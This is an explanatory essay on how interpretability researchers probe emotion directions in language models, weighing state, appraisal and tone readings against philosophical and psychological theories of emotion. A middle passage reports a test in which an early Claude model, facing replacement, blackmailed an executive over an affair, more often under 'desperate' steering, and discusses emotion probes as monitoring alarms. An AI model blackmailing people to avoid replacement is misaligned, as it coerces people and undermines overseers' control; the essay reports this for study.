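# Should interpretability research probe a language model's emotions as states or as appraisals of objects?

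## What do researchers measure when they look for an emotion in a language model?

Emotion probing is part of interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal computations. Researchers run texts about joy, fear or anger through a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They record the numbers the model computes as it processes each text and look for patterns that go with each emotion. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found such a pattern for each of 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their employer, the AI company Anthropic. They also found that strengthening some of these patterns changed what the model did.

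It is less clear what the patterns represent. Someone who fears a dog is in a state of fear and also sees the dog as dangerous. The usual method finds a single pattern for "afraid", which doesn't include what is feared. The pattern might therefore represent the state, the view of the dog, or something vaguer that fearful passages share.

### Inside the model

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. "Maria is afraid of the dog" comes to about six. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, often thousands of them, and passes it through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present the process as a running sum. At each token, layer $l$ takes the vector $x^{l-1}$ from the layer below and adds two things to it:

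$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{feedforward output}$$

The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token that could come next. Researchers record the contents of the residual stream at one token and one layer, which are called an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes activations as "lists of raw numbers" that are opaque to a human reader.

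The feedforward part of a layer processes each token separately, while attention moves information between tokens. For every token, the model computes a key, which works like a label on a drawer, and a value, which is what the drawer holds. It also computes a query for the current token and compares it with the keys of that token and all earlier ones. It turns the matches into weights that sum to one and adds the weighted mix of values to the current token's residual stream. The model keeps the old keys and values in memory, so at token 5,000 it can still use information from token 12.

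These models attend only to the current token and earlier ones. When the model processes "Maria" in the example, it has not yet reached "afraid", so the activation at "Maria" cannot contain her fear. Only a later mention of her name could carry it. The stored keys and values can also hold unused information that leaves no trace in the activation a researcher records. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a signal that tracked a speaker's emotion at every token and found nothing convincing. They suggested that the model might hold such a state implicitly in its keys and values and recall it when needed.

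### Directions, probes and steering

An activation is a list of numbers, which can be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Much interpretability work rests on the hypothesis that models represent properties as directions in that space, so an activation that points further along the "afraid" direction contains more of whatever "afraid" stands for. A linear probe measures how far an activation points along a direction. Ferrando and colleagues explain that a researcher can build a sentiment probe by collecting activations on positive and negative sentences and training a classifier to separate them with a flat boundary. The sentiment direction is perpendicular to that boundary. Emotion researchers often skip the classifier and subtract one average activation from another, for example the average for other stories from the average for fearful stories, and call the result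 an emotion vector.

Scoring a new text then takes one line of arithmetic. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, average the activations over the text to get $\bar{h}$ and project the average onto the emotion vector $v$:

$$z = \frac{\bar{h} \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Suppose a toy model has only three numbers per activation, and its "afraid" direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length one. The activation (2, −1, 3) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0 × (−1) + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. The activation (6, 5, 0) also scores 3.6. The middle number doesn't affect the score, so if the model encoded the dog there, researchers couldn't detect it from the "afraid" score. A real activation has thousands of numbers, so it could easily encode the dog without changing the score.

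A good probe score shows that the activations contain information about an emotion, but Ferrando and colleagues stress that it does not show that the model uses that information. Researchers usually check this by steering, which means adding the vector to the activations while the model runs and watching what changes. Khan and colleagues add or subtract an amount equal to 1%, 2.5% or 5% of each activation's length.

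Steering can have large effects. In one test by Sofroniew and colleagues, an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant at a fictional company. The assistant learned that another AI system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the change was having an affair. Without steering, the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the typical activation length raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to zero.

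The experiment shows that the "desperate" direction affects behaviour, but not what the direction represents. Adding the vector might have made the model portray an assistant in a desperate state, or it might have made the replacement look like an intolerable threat, and either would lead to more blackmail. A simple shift towards negativity is a poorer explanation, because adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector lowered the blackmail rate.

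### The vocabulary of emotion

Valence is how good or bad an emotion or evaluation is. Joy has positive valence, while grief and terror have negative valence. Arousal is how intense or activated an emotion is, and terror has higher arousal than gloom. An appraisal is an evaluation of a situation on some dimension, such as whether it is pleasant, whether anyone can control it, or who caused it. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, by the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), points out that the same event can frighten one person and excite another, depending on how each appraises it. The object of an emotion is what it is about, which in Maria's case is the dog.

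Anthropic's researchers introduce the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on those of a human under the influence of an emotion and that arise from the model's internal representations of emotion concepts. Sofroniew and colleagues state that functional emotions do not imply any subjective feeling and may work quite differently from human emotions. The company's plain-language summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance.

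Some critics find even this too generous. Goldenberg and Gross argue that fear in a person narrows attention and speeds up decisions, and that nobody has shown comparable changes in Claude. They think a consistent "fear" vector looks more like learned knowledge of what the word means. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise treats the best current evidence as evidence of emotion concepts rather than complete emotions. In *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), the philosopher Williams raises an objection closer to the problem of the dog, that existing tests do not adequately distinguish a pleasant or unpleasant state from a judgement that something is good or bad, the attribution of a state to someone else, or role-play.

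An emotion vector for fear could represent the concept of a condition people get into, or of the danger they see in something. Even if everything the critics say about feeling is true, we might still not know which one the vector represents.

### Maria and the dog

A model processes the sentence "Maria is afraid of the dog", and a probe gives a high score for "afraid". There are at least three things the probe could have found:

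- **A state.** The model represents Maria as being in a condition, fear, and the score measures that.
- **An appraisal.** The model represents the dog as dangerous, at least in Maria's eyes.
- **A tone.** The passage is unpleasant, and the score measures the unpleasantness without assigning it to anyone or anything.

If "the dog" is changed to "the exam", or "Maria" to "Tom", the sentence still describes somebody afraid of something, so a single score for the whole sentence could stay the same on all three readings. To tell the readings apart, a researcher can use a passage with more than one person who could be afraid and more than one thing to fear. For example, the passage could place Maria and Tom in a yard with a dog and a cat, state that Maria is afraid of the dog, and then mention each of the four again in bland sentences such as "Tom sat down" and "The cat sat down". The researcher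 would then measure the "afraid" score at each later mention.

| What the passage states | If the probe finds a state | If it finds an appraisal | If it finds a tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria is afraid of the dog | High at "Maria" | High at "dog" | Much the same at all four |
| Maria is afraid of the cat | Still high at "Maria" | Moves to "cat" | No change |
| Tom is afraid of the dog | Moves to "Tom" | Still high at "dog" | No change |
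| Maria is afraid, but of nothing in particular | Still high at "Maria" | High at neither animal | No change |

Real results would be less clear than the table suggests. "Dog" and "cat" each have their own associations, so a researcher would need to run each swap in both directions and with many animals. In the last row, the model might represent an object that the text leaves out, such as the yard or the evening ahead. Philosophers also disagree about whether fear of nothing in particular is possible. The readings can also be true at the same time. An appraisal belongs to someone, so a model that represents "dangerous, according to Maria" would produce a pattern that depends on both the person and the animal.

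Existing experiments cover parts of the table. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 scenarios in which two people have different emotions, and then referred back to each person. When a person was mentioned again, the probe for that person's emotion rose in the later layers, while the probe for the other person's emotion stayed low. The state reading predicts this result, which is hard to explain as a tone spread evenly over the passage. But the template had a slot for each person's emotion and none for what the emotion was about, so the experiment can't show whether the object of an emotion, such as a dog, would have got its own score.

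Khan and colleagues took eight emotion directions from two small models in the Qwen family, reduced each of a set of tweets to its eight emotion scores, and trained a simple classifier on those scores alone to tell positive tweets from negative ones. The classifier was right 88.66% of the time with the smaller model and 90.70% with the larger, so the scores evidently contain a great deal of information about general positivity and negativity. All three readings predict this. Even a flawless detector of joy and fear would sort most tweets correctly, because joyful tweets tend to be positive and fearful ones negative. The result shows how much emotion and tone overlap, but it doesn't show which of them the directions represent.

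### What a monitor would miss

The distinction matters in practice because developers want to use these scores as alarms. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so relying on their output is riskier and inspecting activations directly is more urgent. Sofroniew and colleagues had already proposed using emotion probes this way. A surge of desperation or anger during deployment could prompt closer checks of the model's output or a human review. Anthropic also includes emotion probes in its welfare assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

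An alarm based on a model's "angry" score would not show what the anger was directed at. In one transcript, a user asks Claude for features to "maximize engagement" among young, lower-income players who spend heavily on a game's chance-based mechanics. The score stays elevated while Claude lists the harms in its reasoning and is somewhat lower once it refuses. The anger may be at the request, which would be a reason to leave the model alone, or at the user, which an operator would want to know about quickly. When the researchers ran a selection of emotion probes over transcripts of training tasks, most of the highest scores came from places where the task itself called for emotional writing, such as playing a character, or where the model was processing emotional material in its prompt. An alarm with a simple threshold would therefore also go off for a furious character in a short story.

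The blackmail test has the same problem in a single transcript. The "desperate" score first jumps on an email from the executive, who is begging a colleague to keep the affair quiet. It is high again when the model reasons its way towards blackmail, minutes before new restrictions take effect. An operator can partly resolve this by checking whose words the model was processing at each jump. This gives some indication of who is desperate, but much less of what they are desperate about. The same score also rises when Claude keeps failing a programming test and when it runs low on tokens in a long coding session. An operator would need to respond differently to an assistant desperate to finish its work than to one desperate to stay switched on.

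## Must an emotion be about something?

An "afraid" vector with no object in it captures only part of an emotion if fear is always fear of something, but it may capture a whole one if fear can occur without an object. The philosophical dispute over this goes back to Franz Brentano, who proposed in 1874 that every mental state has an object. In his view, a person who judges must affirm or deny something, and a person who loves must love something.

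Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality, which in this sense has nothing to do with doing things on purpose. The object need not exist. Kind (2013), in *The Case Against Representationalism About Moods*, gives the example of a belief about Vulcan, a supposed planet that doesn't exist. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* divides Brentano's thesis into two claims, that all mental states are about something and that only mental states are. Undirected anxiety, depression and elation are the obvious counterexamples to the first claim.

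### Object, property and cause

Anthony Kenny applied the idea to emotions in *Action, Emotion and Will* (1963). People can be afraid of a dog, an exam or a stock market crash, but only if they see it as dangerous in some way. Kenny called the dog or the exam the particular object of the fear. Danger, the property that the frightened person sees in each of them, is the fear's formal object. Metapsychology's review of the book describes a lottery winner who says her windfall makes her sad. We want an explanation, and we get one if she has recently joined a cult that considers wealth hateful.

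The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) sets out the argument that Kenny and others drew from this. An emotion that is about something can fit its object or fail to fit it. Fear, for example, fits a dog only if the dog is dangerous. Mere feelings can't be assessed this way. Maria can justify her fear by pointing to the dog's teeth, but nobody can justify the taste of chocolate. So an emotion must be, or at least include, an evaluation.

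Suppose Maria watched a film about a rabid dog last night. This morning her neighbour's elderly poodle wanders up to the fence, and she is terrified that it will bite her. The poodle is the particular object of her fear. Ronald de Sousa, who refined Kenny's scheme in 1987, would call it the target, and would call the prospect of a bite the propositional object, meaning the fact or situation that an emotion is about. The formal object is danger, and since the poodle is harmless, her fear doesn't fit. The film helped cause her fear, but she isn't afraid of the film.

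English uses "about" for both the cause of an emotion and its object, so the two are easy to confuse. Kind notes that someone "grumpy about" losing a football match may be in a bad mood that the defeat caused but that is no more about the match than about anything else. In *Pure Intentionalism About Moods and Emotions*, Mendelovici (2013) gives the example of someone who is irritated at an innocent friend because of stress at work. A story about Maria's morning would probably mention the film, the poodle, the bite and the danger close together, so a probe that responds to the story could be responding to any of them.

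Some emotions also lack a target. A person can be angry that life has turned out a certain way without being angry at anyone. Pitcher's *Emotion* describes someone on a swaying bridge who is afraid of falling into the gorge. The fear is about falling, though no thing, person or animal is its object. Researchers who looked for an emotion's object only at nouns such as "dog" would miss what this fear is about.

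### Where the danger comes in

Most philosophers accept that fear has some connection with danger, but they disagree about whether danger belongs to the content of fear or to the attitude itself. Attitudes can differ while sharing the same content, as when one person believes that the weather is nice and another only hopes so. If Maria fears a poodle, danger could be part of the content of her fear, meaning that she represents the poodle as dangerous. Or it could be part of the attitude, so that fearing the poodle is itself a way of treating it as dangerous.

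Grzankowski (2025), in *Do emotions represent values and how can we tell?*, writes the two options as formulas. Let $F(s, o)$ mean that a subject $s$ fears an object $o$. On the content view, this comes to

$$R(s, \langle o, \text{dangerousness} \rangle)$$

where $R$ is some relation other than fearing, such as judging or perceiving, and the angle brackets hold what the subject judges or perceives, namely that the object is dangerous. On the attitude view, it comes to

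$$\text{Represents-as-dangerous}(s, o)$$

Here the subject represents only the object, and the danger is a feature of how they represent it. Grzankowski compares this with kicking a ball gently, where one kicks only the ball and "gently" describes the kicking.

The oldest content view identifies emotions with judgements. The Stoics held it, and Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum revived it in the twentieth century. On the usual reading, Maria's fear is her judgement that the poodle is dangerous. But people often make such judgements calmly. Deonna and Teroni's *In What Sense Are Emotions Evaluations?* points out that judging Tokyo a dangerous place to live is quite different from being afraid of living there. A nervous flyer can know that flying is safe and still be afraid. Babies and animals seem to feel fear, although they probably can't judge a proposition true. Solomon and Nussbaum responded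 by widening the notion of judgement. For Solomon, the judgement in fear includes a desire to flee, and for Nussbaum it can be wordless and can coexist with the opposite judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if "judgement" covers all that, the claim that emotions are judgements tells us very little.

Christine Tappolet also holds that danger is part of fear's content, but she treats fear as something like a perception rather than a judgement. When Maria fears the poodle, it appears dangerous to her, and this doesn't require her to have a concept of danger. Someone standing on a transparent platform over the Grand Canyon can therefore experience the platform as dangerous while judging it safe, much as a pencil in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. The philosopher Bennett Helm replies that there is something irrational about a fear one knows to be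 groundless, but not about seeing the pencil as bent.

Deonna and Teroni also object that a person can see a dog without help from any earlier state, whereas fear has to get its object from another state, such as sight, memory, belief or imagination. This also explains how people can have emotions about things nobody could see, such as the lack of justice in a country. The objection is more useful for thinking about language models because, if they are right, a representation of the object comes first and the fear attaches to it, so the two could be separate parts.

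Their own theory is an attitude view, on which fear, anger and amusement differ in the way that belief and desire do. They think this is why the same remark can amuse one person and irritate another. Each emotion is a felt readiness of the whole body to act towards its object. In fear the body is ready to neutralise something, and in anger it is ready to retaliate. Danger is only the condition that makes fear correct, and they compare its role to that of truth in belief. A belief that it is raining is correct only if it is true that it is raining, but the content of the belief is just that it is raining.

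Rossi and Tappolet (2020), in *What kind of evaluative states are emotions?*, answer that this argument doesn't keep danger out of the content of fear. Grzankowski agrees, pointing out that content theorists claim that Maria's fear of the poodle consists in representing it as dangerous, not that she fears *that the poodle is dangerous*. Danger can therefore be part of what she represents without being part of what she fears. Rossi and Tappolet also ask what "correct" means here. If a correct fear is one that corresponds to the facts, Deonna and Teroni's theory seems to become the same as Tappolet's. If it is a fear that one ought to have, or has reason to have, Deonna and Teroni still need to explain why danger in particular should determine whether fear is correct.

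The content view also has problems. The quickest argument for it is that a fear can be mistaken, so it must represent something as being the case. But Grzankowski observes that carrying an umbrella in the rain is appropriate without representing anything as prudent. Content theorists also need to explain how an emotion could come to represent a value at all. Schroeter, Schroeter and Jones consider this a significant challenge in *Do Emotions Represent Values?*

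Jesse Prinz's theory gives the body a larger part. He holds that fear is a perception of bodily changes, such as a racing heart. This perception represents danger because its function is to indicate danger, much as a smoke alarm indicates fire without showing where it is. The perception's content therefore includes an evaluation. But it doesn't include the poodle, which Maria has to represent through sight or thought.

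Mendelovici describes a case that any theory relying on the body alone struggles to explain. A person looks at a dog and a raccoon and fears the dog, then looks at the same two animals, with the same pounding heart, and fears the raccoon. The two experiences seem to differ, although neither the view nor the bodily reaction has changed. Something has to link the fear to one animal or the other. Psychologists call this the binding problem, or how a mind keeps track of which property belongs to which thing.

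### Feelings and moods

Prinz took the idea that emotions are perceptions of bodily changes from William James, whose theory did not include evaluation. James argued in 1884 that we are afraid because we tremble, which reverses the common-sense order. On his theory, perceiving a danger sets off changes in the body, and fear is the feeling of those changes. A bear that frightens a hiker causes the fear but isn't part of it. The physiologist Walter Cannon objected that the bodily reactions in fear and anger are too alike to distinguish the two emotions, and researchers still haven't settled how distinct those reactions are. Kenny's argument also applies to James's theory, since it is hard to see how a feeling of trembling could be justified or unjustified.

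More recently, Demian Whiting has argued that fear of an icy path is a composite of an objectless feeling of fear and a thought about the ice, and that we take the feeling to be about the ice because the two occur together. Psychologists have a related notion, core affect, a feeling of some valence and arousal that need not be about anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds Whiting's view unpersuasive because most researchers who introspect report that the emotion itself is about the ice. Whiting also appeals to introspection, so the dispute rests on conflicting reports of what emotions feel like. Such reports can't show how a language model stores fear, so the composite view deserves more attention in interpretability than it gets in philosophy.

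Moods are stronger evidence for emotion without an object. The philosopher John Searle pointed out that if you tell me you have a belief, I can always ask what you believe, and "nothing" isn't an answer. But you can be anxious and have no answer when I ask what about. Crane complains in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* that philosophers tend to treat such cases as too obvious to need an argument. The anxious person may be anxious about something they can't identify.

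Followers of Brentano have suggested several objects for moods. Crane and Peter Goldie think a mood can be about the world as a whole. Michael Tye suggests that some apparently undirected states have an object that keeps changing, as when an enraged driver is furious with one car after another. Kenny thought the objects of depression are all the things that seem black, and concluded that "pointless depression is not objectless depression". Carolyn Price thinks moods have a different function from emotions. In her view, fear helps a person deal with a present threat, while a fearful mood adapts them to surroundings where threats are likely.

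Mendelovici accepts that some moods fit these descriptions but thinks that others are about nothing at all. Simply feeling elated seems different from the feeling behind "Everything's great!", and only the second is about the world. On her account, ordinary fear of a dog represents the dog as having a special property, scariness. In an undirected fearful mood, the mind represents the same property without attaching it to anything. She compares emotions to highlighting lines of text in different colours, and a mood to the colour of the ink by itself. Concepts work the same way, since a person can think "cat" without thinking that anything is a cat. The proposal also explains why an anxious mood feels so much like anxiety about an exam. The two share a component, which is attached to the exam only in the second case.

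Kind is willing to grant that moods represent something, but she denies that what they represent determines how they feel. An elated woman walking down the street may find the shabby shopfront, her surly neighbour and the car horns wonderful in turn. The object of her mood keeps changing, but her elation can stay the same. A new father's elation can deepen as he rocks his daughter to sleep, without her or the world seeming any rosier to him. Kind adds that he doesn't seem to go from representing a rosiness that belongs to no particular object to representing a deeper rosiness of the same kind. Mendelovici replies that he does make this change, and compares it to thinking "cat" and then "octopus", which involves no new claim about the world.

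They also disagree about what introspection reveals. When people attend to their experience of a tree, they seem to find only features of the tree, which suggests that the experience consists of what it represents. Kind argues that moods are different, because a person who attends to elation finds the elation itself. Mendelovici concedes this but argues that the same qualities also occur in emotions that have objects, where they seem to belong to the object, as scariness seems to belong to the dog. Mendelovici concludes that these qualities must be things the mind represents. Cassaghi (2024), in *I Don't Feel like That*, instead denies that moods have a feel of their own.

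Most of these objections concern how moods feel. A model could represent danger without attaching it to anything even if Kind is right that no such representation explains a feeling. But one of her objections also applies to models: she doubts that anyone has explained what it is to represent unattached scariness. It might just mean representing that something scary is present, in which case the scariness belongs to something unidentified. Texts can have the same ambiguity. "Maria knew that something was in the yard" gives her fear an object that the next sentence might identify, while "Maria had been uneasy for weeks" may not give her unease an object at all. A model could plausibly represent the first with a placeholder for the missing object and the second without one.

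### What an "afraid" pattern without an object could be

These theories all describe what it is for a person to be afraid. A model that processes a story about Maria only has to represent her as afraid, and it might do so in a way that matches none of the theories. Still, each theory describes a structure that researchers could look for.

| Account of fear | What an "afraid" pattern with no object in it could be | Where the dog would be |
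|---|---|---|
| Judgement | The concept of danger, which calm judgements also use | In the same judgement, as the thing that is dangerous |
| Perception of value | The way something looks when it appears dangerous | In the same experience, as the thing that appears so |
| Evaluative attitude | Fear itself, with a gap for an object | In a separate state, such as a sight or a memory, which fills the gap |
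| Bodily appraisal | A general danger signal | In a separate state linked to the signal |
| Feeling | The whole emotion | In a thought that happens to accompany it |
| Mood about the world | Fear of everything, whose object researchers have overlooked | Included with everything else |
| Unattached value | The component that fear of a dog and a fearful mood share | Bound to the component in fear of the dog, and absent in the mood |

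Every row allows for a component that stays the same whatever Maria fears, so finding one "afraid" direction that works for many objects doesn't favour any of the theories. They do make different predictions about a vet who calmly handles a dog she knows is dangerous and a man who is terrified of a poodle he knows is harmless. If the pattern is the concept of danger used in calm judgements, it should be stronger for the vet's dog. If it is an appearance, an attitude or a feeling, it should be stronger for the man. A researcher would have to describe both cases without words like "dangerous" and "terrified", because otherwise the probe could be responding only to the vocabulary.

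It is harder to tell an appearance of danger from an attitude of fear. Grzankowski thinks experiments could do it, because only the content view requires a stand-in for danger that other mental processes can use. In his example, a gear in a watch is designed to turn in step with the minute hand, but it doesn't represent where the hand is. A desert ant looking for food, by contrast, tracks its distance and direction from the nest. If it follows that record back and the nest isn't there, it searches in widening loops until it finds the nest. To decide whether to keep searching, the ant has to use something inside it that stands in for the missing nest.

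An "afraid" score that only rises and falls with frightening text could be like the gear. A story could provide better evidence for the content view. Suppose Maria is afraid of a dog in the first chapter and never appears again. Many pages later, the dog trots towards Tom, who has never seen it before, and the model writes that Tom's companion pulls him across the road. Researchers would then need to show that the model stored "dangerous" with the dog when it processed the first chapter, and that if they remove this stored information, the companion no longer pulls Tom across.

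## What do psychologists say an emotion is made of?

Philosophers usually tie each emotion to a single evaluation, such as danger for fear. Since the 1960s, many psychologists have split that evaluation into several appraisals and asked which combination goes with each emotion. Other psychologists start from core affect, a feeling that need not be about anything. In their view, a person comes to feel fear or anger by connecting core affect with an object or interpreting it in some other way.

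### From Arnold to the appraisal dimensions

Magda Arnold gave appraisal its modern meaning in a theory on which a person perceives something, appraises it as good or bad for themselves, and feels drawn towards it or away from it. Arnold (1960) held that an emotion is directed at an object, whereas a feeling only registers how something affects us. The feeling can change while the emotion stays the same. For example, anger is rather pleasant to express without fear of retaliation, but very unpleasant to suppress. So "valence" can mean how an emotion feels or how it evaluates its object, and in anger these can differ. Reisenzein (2006), in *Arnold's theory of emotion in historical perspective*, places Arnold in a tradition that began with Brentano and his students, which helps explain why emotions have objects from the start in her theory.

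Arnold thought of appraisal as quick and intuitive. Robert Zajonc nevertheless argued in 1980 that emotion comes before the perception and thinking that supposedly produce it. In *Appraisals are direct, immediate, intuitive, and unwitting…and some are reflective…*, Kappas (2006) blames Zajonc's article for a lasting misunderstanding of appraisals. Most appraisal theorists now accept that some appraisals are calculated on the spot, while others come from memory, as when you see a dog that once bit you and remember that it is dangerous.

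Richard Lazarus, who did most to popularise the approach, divided appraisal into two parts. In primary appraisal, people register whether an event matters to their goals, whether it helps or hinders them, and what is at stake for their sense of self. In secondary appraisal, they assess who deserves blame or credit, whether they can cope, and how things are likely to turn out. Lazarus summarised each pattern of answers as a "core relational theme". The theme of sadness is an irrevocable loss, and the theme of anger is a demeaning offence against oneself or one's own. *Progress on a cognitive-motivational-relational theory of emotion* (1991) applies the analysis to anger, anxiety, sadness and pride. The themes resemble Kenny's formal objects because they specify the kind of thing a person faces but not the particular loss or offence.

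Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth wanted to compare all emotions on the same scales. In a 1985 study of 15 emotions, they asked people to recall a time they had felt a particular emotion and to rate the situation on eight proposed dimensions. They reduced the ratings to six dimensions: pleasantness, certainty, anticipated effort, attention, whether oneself or another person was responsible, and how much circumstances controlled what happened.

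Theorists disagree about the exact list of appraisals. *Appraisal Theories of Emotion* (Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues, 2013) finds substantial agreement on a core set and illustrates it with a woman whose neighbour keeps her awake. She sees the neighbour as the cause of the problem (agency). The problem frustrates something she wants (goal incongruence), and she doesn't know (certainty) whether she can do anything about it (control). Some theorists add novelty, fairness or urgency.

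Klaus Scherer proposed that appraisals happen in order. A person first checks whether something is new and relevant, then what caused it and what it implies for their goals, then whether they can control it, and finally whether it fits their own standards and those of their group. In later versions of the theory, the checks can run at the same time but still produce their first results in that order. Moors and colleagues note that other appraisal theorists find even this too restrictive.

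Most of these theorists would call an emotion a process rather than a state, because appraisals, bodily changes, impulses to act and feelings keep altering one another. *Appraisal Theory* (Ellsworth, 2013) compares emotion to a river that language divides into separate pools. If a person feels slightly less certain or slightly more in control, the emotion changes, usually into one that has no name. On this view, the 171 emotion words that Anthropic's researchers used would mark points in a continuous space, and a model might represent many emotions that fall between them.

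### One event, several emotions

Suppose Maria comes home to find the gate open and her dog gone. What she feels depends on what she takes to have happened.

| What Maria believes | Pleasantness | Certainty | Who is responsible | Likely emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A storm blew the gate open and a car killed the dog | Very low | High | Nobody | Sadness |
| She left the gate open and a car killed the dog | Very low | High | Herself | Guilt |
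| Tom left the gate open and a car killed the dog | Very low | High | Someone else | Anger |
| The gate is open and the dog may be in danger | Low | Low | Unclear | Fear |

Only the responsibility changes across the first three rows. In real life Maria would probably be sad in all three, with guilt or anger on top. Moors and colleagues cite infants as evidence that agency makes this difference, since a baby's general distress separates into sadness and anger once the baby can perceive differences in who or what caused something. They also cite cross-cultural research in which Japanese people were more likely to blame themselves for bad outcomes and feel shame, while Americans were more likely to blame others and feel anger.

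People can appraise the same event differently, and so feel different emotions about it. *The Emotion Process* (Scherer and Moors, 2018) describes a survey of more than 3,000 working adults, who imagined overhearing two friends say unpleasant things about them at a party. Anger was the most common answer, at 42.8%, followed by sadness at 38.3% and contempt at 23.8%, but 14.2% chose good humour. The figures add up to more than 100% because many people gave more than one answer.

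Responsibility alone doesn't determine whether someone gets angry. Ellsworth observes that some people are slow to anger at someone who was careless rather than malicious, while others get angry at a dog or a baby that is in their way. She thinks the known dimensions can take us "to the neighborhood, but not to the street address", meaning that they don't capture the fine shade of the emotion. They also don't specify whom the emotion is directed at. If the postman had left the gate open instead of Tom, every entry in the third row would stay the same. "Someone else is responsible" would still be true, but Maria would be angry at a different person.

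A researcher might therefore find a separate direction in a language model for every appraisal and still be unable to tell whom Maria blames, or whose appraisal the scores reflect. If Tom feels guilty about the gate while Maria is angry with him, a single passage contains two appraisals of the same act: Tom's "I am responsible" and Maria's "someone else is responsible".

Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins came closer to including the object in *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (1988). They sorted emotions by what a person evaluates:

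- **Events**, which people judge against their goals. Maria is distressed that the dog died.
- **Agents**, whose actions people judge against standards. Maria disapproves of what Tom did.
- **Objects**, which people like or dislike. Maria loved the dog.

"Object" has a narrower meaning here than in philosophy, where the death and Tom's carelessness would also count as objects. In this scheme, anger combines the first two kinds of evaluation, because Maria is displeased about the death and disapproves of the action that led to it. Looking for a single object of her anger could be a mistake, since a language model might link the displeasure to the accident and the disapproval to Tom. But the scheme specifies only the kind of object, so "disapproves of an agent" doesn't identify Tom.

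### Do appraisals cause emotions?

Saying that Maria is angry because she blames Tom treats the blame as a cause of her anger. The blame might instead be part of the anger itself, and Lazarus was inclined to see it as both.

In *Appraisal is Transactional, Not All-inclusive, and Cognitive in a Broad Sense*, Moors defends the causal reading, in which appraisal is the immediate cause of an emotion. An event and a goal can't produce an emotion by themselves, because a threat doesn't frighten someone who hasn't registered it. Some process has to relate the event to the goal, and that process is appraisal. Moors admits that this is hard to test, because researchers can't observe an appraisal directly. They have to infer it from a person's responses, which often count as parts of the emotion.

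Ellsworth doubts that it makes sense to ask whether appraisals cause an emotion or are part of it. She compares them to water, which causes a seed to become a plant and is also an essential component of the plant. When a person notices something new, their heart slows and their attention shifts, and she sees no principled way to decide whether the emotion has already started or is about to start.

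Smith and Ellsworth's recall method can't settle the dispute. People who recall feeling guilty will report having blamed themselves, but this is partly because self-blame is part of what we mean by "guilt". Changing the appraisal and measuring what follows is a better test. Scherer and Moors explain that experimenters can stage an event, for example by insulting participants, or ask them to imagine a bad event over which they had little control. Experimenters can set the appraisal more precisely with imagined events, but participants may then respond as they believe an angry or frightened person would.

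Even a clean result would show only that appraisals affect heart rate, expression or the urge to act. That would be true whether appraisals are part of an emotion or a cause of it, since one part of a process can change the others. Much of the dispute is therefore about where an emotion begins. The dispute is more concrete for a language model, because it affects what we should expect to find in the "angry" vector. If the model represents blame as part of anger, the vector should contain blame. If it represents blame as a cause of anger, blame could have a separate direction, and researchers might be able to remove it from the "angry" vector without losing much.

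### Feelings that acquire an object

James Russell's account reverses this order, starting with a feeling he calls core affect. He proposed that a waking person is always somewhere on two scales, one from displeasure to pleasure and the other from sleepy to activated. An event can change core affect, but so can lack of sleep, hormones, caffeine or something the person can't identify. Core affect that lasts without being attributed to anything is called a mood. If the person attributes the change to something, they have a feeling about that thing. A full emotional episode usually also includes an appraisal of the object, bodily changes, some action, and the recognition that one is afraid or angry.

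Suppose Maria has slept badly and is on edge before she sees the neighbour's poodle. If she attributes her unease to the poodle, the unease becomes fear of the poodle. This attribution is a separate step from feeling uneasy, and it can be mistaken. Appraisal theorists would more naturally say that she is afraid because the poodle looks threatening to her.

Core affect alone doesn't distinguish fear from anger, since both are usually unpleasant and high in arousal. Ellsworth complains that calling a person aroused and negative reveals almost nothing about what separates fear, anger, grief and disgust. Russell can answer that these emotions differ in their object and in how the person appraises it. A probe that distinguishes fearful passages from angry ones must then detect something besides valence and arousal, although that could be only vocabulary.

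### Was it the weather?

Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore, the same Clore who helped sort emotions by their objects, tested whether people can attach a feeling to the wrong thing. *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983) reports their two experiments, and *Mood as Information* (Schwarz and Clore, 2003) describes how the experiments came about.

In the first experiment, 61 undergraduates each spent time in a small, dark, soundproof room. The experimenters told some that the room made people tense and depressed, told others that it made people elated, and told the rest nothing about its effects. Each student then described a happy or sad event from their own life in detail, and rated their happiness and satisfaction with life as a whole. Students who described a sad event gave lower ratings, unless they blamed the room for their mood. What students had heard about the room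 didn't affect the ratings of those who described a happy event.

The design was meant to rule out the possibility that a bad mood lowers the ratings by bringing sad memories to mind. All the students in the sad group had just spent time on a sad memory, but it had little effect on the ratings of those who could blame the room for their mood. The students seem to have treated the feeling itself as evidence about their lives unless they had a reason to discount it.

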